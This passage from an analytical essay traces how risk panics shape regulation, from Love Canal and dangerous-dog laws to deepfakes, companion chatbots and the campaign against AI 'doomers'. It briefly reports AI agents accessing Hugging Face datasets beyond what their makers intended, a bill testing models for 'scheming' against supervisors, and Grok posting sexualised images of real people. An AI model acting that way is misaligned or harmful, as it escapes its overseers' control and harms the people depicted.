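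A thousand residents can therefore become alarmed on the basis of only two clues. If the spill is harmless, the first two residents will both have misleading clues 9 per cent of the time. When the first two disagree, their clues cancel and the process starts again with the next pair, which brings the total chance of a false alarm to about 16 per cent. The town is just as likely to dismiss a real danger. Each resident reasons sensibly, but they would almost certainly have reached the truth eventually if they had compared clues instead of conclusions.

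A consensus based on so little evidence should also break easily. If a trusted laboratory published one reassuring test that was no more accurate than a resident's own clue, the next resident with a reassuring clue would be back at even odds and would say "harmless".

Kuran and Sunstein note that some people distrust companies and others distrust environmental groups, so a cascade can spread through one part of society without reaching the rest. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues give culture a larger role in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein's later work. In their view, regulating a risk also means endorsing one contested vision of society over another. If they are right, more test results won't settle some disputes about risk.

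### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The company covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the school board for a dollar. A school and more than 200 houses went up there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and tests later found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements.

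Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read about the chemicals at Love Canal in the *Niagara Falls Gazette* in June 1978 and began going door to door. She told neighbours to report every possible symptom to their doctors, even a couple of extra pimples. Her homeowners' association later took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. Kuran and Sunstein call her an "availability entrepreneur", their term for anyone who tries to set off a cascade. The term overlaps with "moral entrepreneur" but also covers, for example, companies that publicise huge damages awards to win limits on lawsuits.

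In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. At one point residents screamed at him that he was murdering their children. Officials who doubted the danger had little to gain by saying so, because anyone who questioned it risked being called an accessory to a cover-up. Kuran and Sunstein say that some officials pretended to share the alarm. As doubters fall silent, other people hear fewer doubts and find it harder to hold on to their own, which may eventually disappear.

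Early in 1980 Carey appointed a panel of experts, who endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but their findings made almost no difference. In May *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Reviewers later found the study badly flawed. That month, some residents held two federal environmental officials hostage, and the next day President Jimmy Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

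A purely informational cascade, in which people believe a claim only because others seem to, should have weakened once a credible panel reported. This one didn't, which suggests that people were afraid to voice doubts or did not trust the panel. It is hard to tell from the history which mattered more.

Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the contamination a significant risk to anyone. Later research only partly supports them. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, followed 5,052 people to 1996 and found 304 cancers, slightly fewer than expected from rates elsewhere in New York State, excluding New York City. Bladder and kidney cancers were more than 40 per cent above expectation, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the excess. Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal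 residents*, found a statistically significant rise in premature births among children born there before the evacuation. Gibbs and her neighbours seem to have overestimated the danger, but the dump did some harm.

Kuran and Sunstein don't regard all cascades as mistakes. Campaigners often do good by getting people to discuss a problem they have long ignored. Silence can also cascade. If people who warn about global warming are treated as fanatics, others who privately agree will keep quiet, and a serious danger will look like a fringe worry.

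### Events and policy windows

Most cascades need a trigger. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied one kind, the focusing event. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it harms, or could have harmed, a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials and industry lobbyists cannot first agree in private on how to describe the problem. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for about fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

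Birkland also found that damage alone does not produce reform. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers brought Congress proposals for reducing future losses. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and members of Congress talked mostly about relief money.

John Kingdon explained why a ready proposal matters in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have developed, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which an advocate can bring all three together. Specialists often have the proposal first and wait, sometimes for years, for a problem to attach it to. The window closes when attention moves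 on, when people believe the problem has been dealt with, or when sympathetic officials lose their jobs.

The Superfund law, passed after Love Canal, fits this account well. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a bill on abandoned dumps before the story broke in 1978. By 1980, polls showed that 80 per cent of Americans favoured prompt federal action. That November, Carter lost the presidency and the Democrats lost the Senate, so the bill's supporters rushed a compromise through before the new Congress arrived. Carter signed it in December, with $1.6 billion for clean-ups over five years.

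Lawmakers can also attach a ready proposal to the wrong problem. TWA flight 800 crashed off New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and many Americans suspected a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein report that a White House commission took 45 days to propose new safeguards against terrorism, and that President Bill Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. The estimated cost to taxpayers was $400 million a year. In 2000 federal investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded. Regulators did not require airlines to make their tanks less flammable until 2008, after long arguments over the cost.

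### A victim with a name

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will pay far more to save one known person than to save one unidentified person. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), participants could donate up to $5 that they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read that food shortages threatened millions of people in several African countries gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations.

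This result has not held up well. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 measured effects and found only a very weak effect overall. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the Rokia experiment, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found no effect.

A named victim helps a campaign in ways unrelated to strangers' generosity, so small donations in laboratory experiments are a poor basis for explaining legislation. Parents can testify at a hearing, editors can print a photograph, and sponsors can name the bill after the child, as with Megan's Law, the rules on telling a community when a convicted sex offender moves in. Photographs of the girl who died after taking the sulfanilamide elixir were useful in 1937 because newspapers could print them.

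*If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes Britain's 2001 campaign against foot-and-mouth disease, in which officials slaughtered millions of animals and continued after the epidemic had waned. Then a newspaper ran a photograph of Phoenix, a cute twelve-day-old calf due to be killed, and the government changed its policy. Such stories show that a picture of one victim can change policy, but not how often this happens, because they are easy to collect and nobody counts the photographs that changed nothing.

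### Catastrophes that have not happened

People tend to neglect the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no victims to photograph. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this neglect "the tragedy of the uncommons". In the more familiar tragedy of the commons, people who share a resource such as a fishery take too much from it, but they suffer the consequences repeatedly and can learn to cooperate. With a rare global catastrophe, they may never get those repeated chances to learn.

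The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener, lists three causes: unavailability, mass numbing and underdeterrence. Unavailability means that people tend to think something is unlikely if they can't recall an example of it, which is the availability heuristic in reverse. Underdeterrence means that the threat of legal punishment is too weak. A company can't pay damages beyond what it owns, and after a large enough disaster there might be no working court to sue it in.

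Slovic, a psychologist, has studied numbing most closely. He starts from the old finding that the brighter a light is, the more it must brighten before people notice a change. In some studies, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If feelings about deaths followed the same rule, a million deaths would feel only a thousand times as bad as one. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), whose work Slovic describes, asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seem to have judged by the share of lives saved more than by the number.

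Slovic wrote about genocide, where people have already died and reporters can find witnesses, and he says his account needs more testing. For a disaster that has never happened, elected officials' incentives may matter more than numbing. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills a million people. That averages 10,000 deaths a year, but the chance that a four-year term passes without the accident is about 96 per cent. A hazard that killed 10,000 people every year would cause 40,000 deaths in the same term, and many of the bereaved would write to their representatives.

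Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that a disaster will kill a million people during a legislator's term, and the legislator passes a costly law that halves that chance. On average the law saves 20,000 lives over the term, but it raises the chance of a term without the disaster only from 96 to 98 per cent. Voters see the cost, and a rival who opposed the law would almost certainly have had a disaster-free term to boast about too.

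Four quiet years are also very weak evidence that the danger is imaginary. Someone who began at even odds on whether the 1 per cent risk was real should still think there is a 49 per cent chance that it is. People sounding the alarm are also unlikely to see their figure confirmed in that time. A cascade could form around a made-up figure, and there would be no physical test, such as testing basements, to check it.

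Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about risks of this kind, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar hazards such as waste dumps. He argues that the best case for acting in advance is that societies can't learn from a catastrophe by trial and error, but also that a careless precaution could cause another catastrophe. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) complains that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget a basic rule of safety: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. The rule is sound, but lawmakers applying it must still decide which estimate of the likelihood to use.

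Legislators sometimes act on catastrophic risks. In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That same month, a committee of the House of Representatives told NASA to plan a search for large asteroids that might hit the Earth. The collision was a focusing event with no victims, astronomers had a proposal ready, and no industry stood to lose money from a survey of the sky.

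### Getting a bill through

Once a harm has lawmakers' attention, whether it gets regulated depends heavily on what kind of law it would require. Legislators can act more easily when they have an existing law to copy. A new kind of rule needs new definitions, and arguments over them can outlast the public's interest. When British politicians became alarmed by horror videos, they could extend the country's existing system of age certificates for cinema films.

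A law is also more likely to pass if organised opponents have little to lose from it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one in which each member has a little at stake. A law that spreads small benefits over the whole public and puts large costs on one industry will therefore face active opposition and get only weak support. Strong opponents can block a law even when almost everything else favours it. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty young children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. After this focusing event, bereaved parents lobbied senators in person, and polls showed overwhelming support for wider background checks on gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for the measure in April 2013, but it needed 60 votes to go forward.

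Finally, ministers like rules they can announce in a sentence. A minimum age or a product ban is that simple, and reporters can check whether the government has delivered it. A duty to keep some risk "acceptably low" immediately raises the question of how low. But a simple rule often targets something easy to recognise that tends to accompany the harm, rather than the harm itself, as the police at the English resorts did with scooters and anoraks.

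These generalisations come from a handful of cases, and vivid harms often have all three advantages at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The generalisations suggest that a ban on sharing sexual deepfakes should pass more easily than a duty to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but only a count of laws can show whether it does.

### Dangerous dogs

Dog attacks offer a way to test whether governments simply react to media storms, because the triggering event is small, the victim is often a child, and several countries have had similar scares. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, compared the policies of several Western European states, then looked more closely at Britain and Germany.

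They found that the Pavlovian account is partly right. Under certain political conditions, a single dog bite can present ministers with a "forced choice", and a crisis may briefly remove the usual obstacles to new policy. But each country's institutions shaped what its government did.

In the spring of 1991, dogs badly injured several people in Britain, including a six-year-old girl in Bradford, and the attacks caused a public scare. That June, the House of Commons took the Dangerous Dogs Bill through all its stages in one day. The Act came into force in August and banned four types of dog, including the pit bull terrier.

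In June 2000, two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in a schoolyard in Hamburg, Germany. German politicians were as quick as British ones to promise action, but public order is mainly the business of the German states, and they adopted different rules with different lists of breeds. In 2002 the country's highest administrative court threw out Lower Saxony's breed rules because the state government had issued them by decree, without a statute from the state parliament. Two years later the Constitutional Court upheld a federal ban on importing certain breeds but struck down a federal ban on breeding them, because that subject belonged to the states. A British government with a majority faced neither obstacle, so it legislated faster and had less reason to stop and reconsider.

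British police enforced the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 vigorously for a short time, but their enforcement was then "patchy", according to Lodge and Hood, cited in Harding's *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (2022). Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014. Between those amendments, the High Court called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute", according to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025).

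Ministers still used the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 again in 2023. In September, the day after a fatal attack in Staffordshire, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised to ban the American XL bully. The government did not need a new act of Parliament because the 1991 Act allowed ministers to add a type of dog to the banned list by order. The first restrictions took effect on 31 December.

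## Who is cast as the villain in the AI debate

British ministers could ban the XL bully quickly in 2023 because most people already agreed on which breed to blame. There is no such agreement about AI. Depending on who is speaking, the culprit is a schoolboy with an app, a student who cheats, a chatbot company, its chief executive, the software itself, a data center, China, or the people who warn about the software. Lawmakers tend to choose rules that suit the culprit they have in mind.

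### How to make a folk devil

In Cohen's account, as The Open University summarises it, people identify a folk devil, dramatise it as alien and dangerous, and react more strongly against it. To dramatise it, they need a name, a typical story, a symbol such as the mods' anorak, and a motive. The motive probably matters most, because people want to punish someone if they see malice, and otherwise want to repair the damage.

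Opponents of data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have taken much the same steps. In their typical story, a technology giant arrives in a small place, uses up its water and strains its power supply, all for profit. Felled trees may be their best symbol so far. Walsh (2026), in *Google data centers face backlash over Finland forest clearances*, gives a reported figure of 400,000 trees felled. The felling was followed by a halt to the work and environmental reviews. A cleared forest is more striking in a photograph than an overloaded grid, though the grid may affect more people.

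In 2001, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared blame for modern technological risks to roulette, because companies, officials and experts accuse one another and it is hard to predict who will be blamed. His comparison fits the AI debate better than Cohen's picture of a single outcast group.

### Blaming the user

The maker of sexual deepfakes comes closest to a classic folk devil. In the typical story, a schoolboy feeds a classmate's photograph into a "nudify" app, and few people doubt that he means to humiliate her. The term "folk devil" describes how people picture everyone who does this and doesn't imply that he is innocent.

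People who blame a harm on individual wrongdoers usually want to make it a crime. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual deepfakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

Students who cheat with AI get a milder version of the same treatment under university misconduct rules. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that universities put students in a double bind by promoting AI across the curriculum and then punishing its use in coursework. They also point out that AI detectors are unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own because it was so inaccurate. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. Like the police who watched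 for anoraks, a teacher who relies on a detector will catch many people who have done nothing wrong. Luccioni and LaCroix argue persuasively that cheating isn't purely the student's fault, but a student who hands in a chatbot's essay as his own has still cheated.

### Blaming the company or the machine

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the name "Big AI" alongside "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma". The name implies a motive. In the typical story about companion chatbots, a lonely teenager confides in a program that keeps him talking when it should direct him to get help, because the company profits from his attention.

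People who blame a company want it to have legal duties to its customers and to pay when it fails them. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

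The AI executive is cast as a very rich man who warns that his product might end the world but keeps building it. Critics on the left and right attribute this to greed, or see the warnings as a way to advertise how powerful the product is.

Others blame the machine. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI gained access to datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object to calling these agents "rogue". They see the incident as a security failure by OpenAI and think the ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety should apply. The philosopher Singer (2026) cites the same incident in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* as evidence that people were right to warn that AI might not do as it is told. Both views can be right, because an agent can do something its makers never intended and its makers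 can still be responsible.

Blaming the machine leads to bans or licences, because a program can't go to prison or pay damages. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill's definitions attribute a suspect motive to the systems, because one of the things testers would look for is "scheming behavior", meaning attempts by a system to deceive the people supervising it.

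Luccioni and LaCroix think that laws aimed at "AI" as a single thing are bound to fail because the word covers so many different technologies. They note that South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human thought, while the European Union stresses autonomy. Their conclusion seems too strong, since lawmakers can write a narrower definition based on what a system can do or where people use it. But that definition becomes harder to write as the debate casts a broader range of technologies as the villain.

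### Blaming a site or a foreign rival

Because a data centre is built in a known place, its opponents can ask officials there to stop construction. Luccioni and LaCroix list New York State, San Francisco, Hamilton in Ontario and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted construction. A moratorium gives residents a visible result, but it does little about a deepfake or a chatbot running on computers somewhere else.

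Unlike blaming other villains, blaming China can justify having fewer rules at home. In the typical story, China is racing the United States to develop AI because it wants to dominate. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has targeted this rival by restricting exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) describes how officials can use the same story at home to treat any slowdown of American companies as dangerous, on the grounds that American technological primacy is a matter of national security.

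None of this proves that lawmakers choose a rule because of whom they blame. A city council can't license AI models but can refuse a building permit, so it might choose a moratorium no matter whom it blamed. Politicians may also start with a law they know how to pass and then describe a villain to fit it. Some laws cover two villains. The TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly punishes individuals, but it also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

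### The campaign against "doomers"

"Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. In 2026 many critics used it almost interchangeably with "effective altruist", though the terms mean different things. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The movement's early members gave to causes such as malaria nets, and some later decided that AI was one of the greatest dangers and began funding work to make it safe.

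The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year in AI, that the movement warning of human extinction from AI is "top-down" rather than grassroots. She says its money comes mainly from a few billionaires, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. She puts the total at $1.6 billion, spread over hundreds of organisations. About $780 million came from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's main funding organisation, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy also gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a YouTube science channel that she says is tailored to children.

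The funding exists, and groups that call themselves independent should disclose it, but $1.6 billion overstates the size of the campaign. By her own account, $665 million of it came from one donation of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, which the Future of Life Institute converted into dollars. That doesn't show how much the institute spent on campaigning. Two of the three categories of Open Philanthropy grants she adds up also cover global catastrophes in general. Knowing who paid for a warning also doesn't establish whether it is true, and one reader commented under the article that "the easiest panics are based on legitimate problems".

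Weiss-Blatt's criticism of particular proposals is more convincing, because anyone can check it without tracing funding. The Center for AI Safety proposed banning open-source models, which anyone can download, if training them took more than 10²³ calculations. That would have banned Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and which is now far behind the best models. Another proposal was for a twenty-year pause. Gladstone AI, working under a US government contract, suggested that releasing certain models could be punishable by jail.

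In September 2026, after leaders of AI companies called for slower development, the Trump administration joined the attack on effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump called the fear of an AI takeover "a hoax" and that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, referred to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which makes many separate organisations sound like one enemy. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how officials used memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

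Other writers supplied a typical story and some symbols. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying he feared the technology would kill everyone. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that the fear seemed heartfelt but presents Coxon as a long-time believer whose network had helped to stage the exit. Bankman-Fried became a symbol, and *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) links him to Anthropic in its title. Singer quotes a White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families", presumably because some of them care about farmed animals' welfare. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that Trump's allies also chose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the face of doomerism.

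The accusers disagree about the motive:

- Lewis, in *AI hysteria is out of control*, wrote in 2023 that alarmed experts wanted regulation that would depend on their own expertise, and that the licences they proposed would protect the existing technology giants.
- Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reports critics' claims of a coordinated campaign with ties to a major Democratic donor.
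- Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues from the left that the philosophy gave Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth.

Futrelle, also writing from the left, thinks the movement has far worse faults than doomerism (*What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, 2026). Critics accuse effective altruists of wanting to strangle the AI industry, protect its largest companies and help the Democrats, but it is hard to believe that the same people want all three. Some of these critics seem to have disliked effective altruists before looking for a reason.

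The evidence of coordination is stronger than that for any of these motives. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reports that allies of Anthropic back several organisations that warn about AI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for a slowdown. This charge is less damning than it sounds, since it would also describe a campaign for seat belts. Scribner complicates the story further by noting that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so the supposed enemies of the industry helped to build it. Scribner also notes that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist.

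Singer replies that the movement has directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, and says he is not a doomer himself. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that people judge the movement by its loudest minority, and says many members, even in AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. Both defend the movement's character better than its forecasts, since its charitable work has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

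The Trump administration picked a target that is easy to caricature in effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70 per cent of the movement's members leaned left, 69 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white. Yet the attack doesn't seem to have calmed the public. A *Politico* poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini suggests that anti-AI feeling grew after the campaign began, but warnings from AI companies only days earlier could explain that equally well.

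### When the accused can answer back

The mods Cohen studied had no press office, but in *Rethinking "Moral Panic" for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds* (1995), the British scholars Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued that folk devils were now better defended. Newspapers, magazines and broadcasters had multiplied, some of them run for and by the groups under attack, and pressure groups had learned to respond quickly. When British politicians blamed single mothers for social decay in the early 1990s, campaigners replied on their behalf. McRobbie and Thornton also noted that some folk devils enjoyed the attention, since a tabloid's disapproval could sell records. A less optimistic view, given in an interview in Vice's *Mods, Rockers, Folk Devils, Deviants*, is that media attention usually just underlines how little power folk devils have.

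AI companies can defend themselves in ways that a student who has just failed an AI detector test cannot. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors included OpenAI and Anthropic, which have often disagreed about regulation. A company with that much money can argue over the wording of a bill before most voters have heard of it. It can also blame someone else. When parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, for example, the company's answer pointed to his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

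Critcher, who doubted that there could ever be a serious moral panic about bankers, would expect AI executives to be safe from one too, but they have not been entirely safe. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the industry's political groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. Their money bought access but not popularity. Amodei's case also shows that power is relative, since a company that can easily outspend its critics still has less power than a president.

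Safety advocates can also respond, though with less money. In July 2026 one group, Public First Action, began a $15 million campaign to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). With well-funded speakers on every side, no single description of the villain is likely to win the consensus that a classic moral panic requires.

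### Vandalism, threats and arrests

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a Texas man, and *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they later looked for a woman who might have helped him. Weiss-Blatt had warned in 2024 that some believers in an AI apocalypse were becoming radicalised and that it would take only one to cross the line. The attack is weak evidence about the wider movement, because the case has one defendant and he has not been convicted. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that details about his mental health emerged at a July hearing. The protest groups PauseAI and StopAI both forbid violence.

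In September, protesters ransacked an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to "burn the data centers", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. Luccioni and LaCroix identify the target as Mila, an academic research institute in Montreal. Mila was an odd choice because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. When AI in general is cast as the villain, any institution associated with it can become a target, whatever its work.

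Luccioni and LaCroix also mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam. A demonstration against a Microsoft data centre, also in the Netherlands and perhaps part of the same campaign, ended with hundreds of arrests. Police seized break-in tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*.

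American protests have been much tamer. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*, found that most of those arrested had been peaceful and had broken only "petty rules". The police at Clacton arrested more than twice as many people in one weekend. However, Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, describe threats against local officials. Arrest counts also reflect what the police do as much as what protesters feel, so the poll in Martindale (2026), *Over 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers*, is better evidence of how widespread the opposition is, although most people who oppose a data center don't hate anyone.

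As in 1964, the authorities have begun to watch for the next incident. Sledge and Biddle obtained a document showing that police scan social media for posts against data centres (*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, 2026). *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that Anthropic, one of the companies under attack, is building its own monitoring system. A company has good reason to look out for petrol bombs, but if it or the police treat every critic as a possible arsonist, people who only object to a data centre will come under suspicion, much as boys on scooters did.

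## How sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots came to be regulated

Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes about a year and a half after the school cases that led to it. Regulation of companion chatbots began with lawsuits by bereaved parents and then moved to the state legislatures. At the end of November 2026, there was still no federal law on chatbots and children.

### From a Texas high school to Congress

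In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, copied photographs of girls at his high school from social media, used an AI app to make the girls look naked, and shared the images on Snapchat. One of the girls was Elliston Berry, who was 14. The same month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys there had done much the same to them. Spanish police were already investigating a case in the town of Almendralejo with more than twenty victims, some as young as 11.

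Berry's mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures. The company removed them only after Senator Ted Cruz of Texas took up the case. In June 2024, Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours, a direct response to the family's complaint.

In January 2024, between the school cases and the bill, sexual deepfakes of a much more famous victim, the singer Taylor Swift, spread on X. One post had about 47 million views before X removed it, and the platform then blocked searches for Swift's name for several days. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House let it lapse. The Senate passed it again in January 2026. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that in mid-November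 campaigners, including Paris Hilton, were still asking the House to take it up.

So Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill tied to a schoolgirl from Aledo, but not the bill most closely tied to the best-known victim in the world. Other differences between the bills probably mattered more than their victims. Several of the largest platforms endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed it without objection in February 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Lawmakers also had existing state laws to copy. Nearly every state already punished people who shared real intimate pictures without consent, and Virginia had extended its law to faked ones in 2019.

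The criminal penalties applied immediately. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, which must include reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part of the act, which covers real intimate images as well as fakes.

Critics mostly accepted the act's criminal provisions but objected to its removal rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that because the act has no penalty for false complaints, a small platform with two days to decide will tend to delete content before checking whether the complaint is valid. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has campaigned for victims of image abuse since long before AI was used to make such images, shared some of these worries. Trump gave critics an example of how the rule might be misused when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself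 too."

### Grok

In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction, and Grok would publicly post an altered version underneath, often showing her in a bikini or less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate was based on a sample and included pictures of people in swimwear. The group did not check the prompts, so it doesn't know how many images were made from photographs of real people without their consent.

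Even a much lower number would have been remarkable. Governments moved quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. California's attorney general also opened one. By the middle of January, xAI had restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

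Britain responded to the scandal with a measure it had already prepared. Parliament had voted in 2025 to make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake, even if the maker never shared it, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, within weeks of the scandal. The European Union had also adopted a directive in 2024 that requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add a ban on nudify systems to the EU's general law on AI.

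The episode also exposed a gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which doesn't plainly require anyone to build a tool that refuses requests for sexual deepfakes. Its drafters had in mind a schoolboy who posts a fake picture and a platform that ignores emails from the victim's mother. With Grok, the same company owned the platform and made the tool, and the tool posted the pictures. Platforms' duty to remove such pictures had also not yet taken effect in January.

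Some American states and cities have targeted the tools used to make sexual deepfakes or raised the penalties. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of sixteen nudify websites in August 2024. In April 2025, New Jersey made producing or sharing a sexual deepfake punishable by up to five years in prison. The Westfield student Francesca Mani had campaigned for a law there.

### How many people sexual deepfakes harm

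Campaigners often cite a 2023 finding that 98 per cent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. Like Marty Rimm's figure for Usenet, it measures the share of files that are pornographic and can't be used to work out how many people are harmed.

Surveys are more useful. In 2023, before nudify apps had spread as far as they have now, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 per cent said that someone had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, or threatened to. Thorn, a child protection charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024. About 6 per cent said they had been a target, and about one in eight knew someone who had. The true rates could be higher because some victims never find out and others won't tell a pollster. People may also be mistaken about whether a picture was AI-made.

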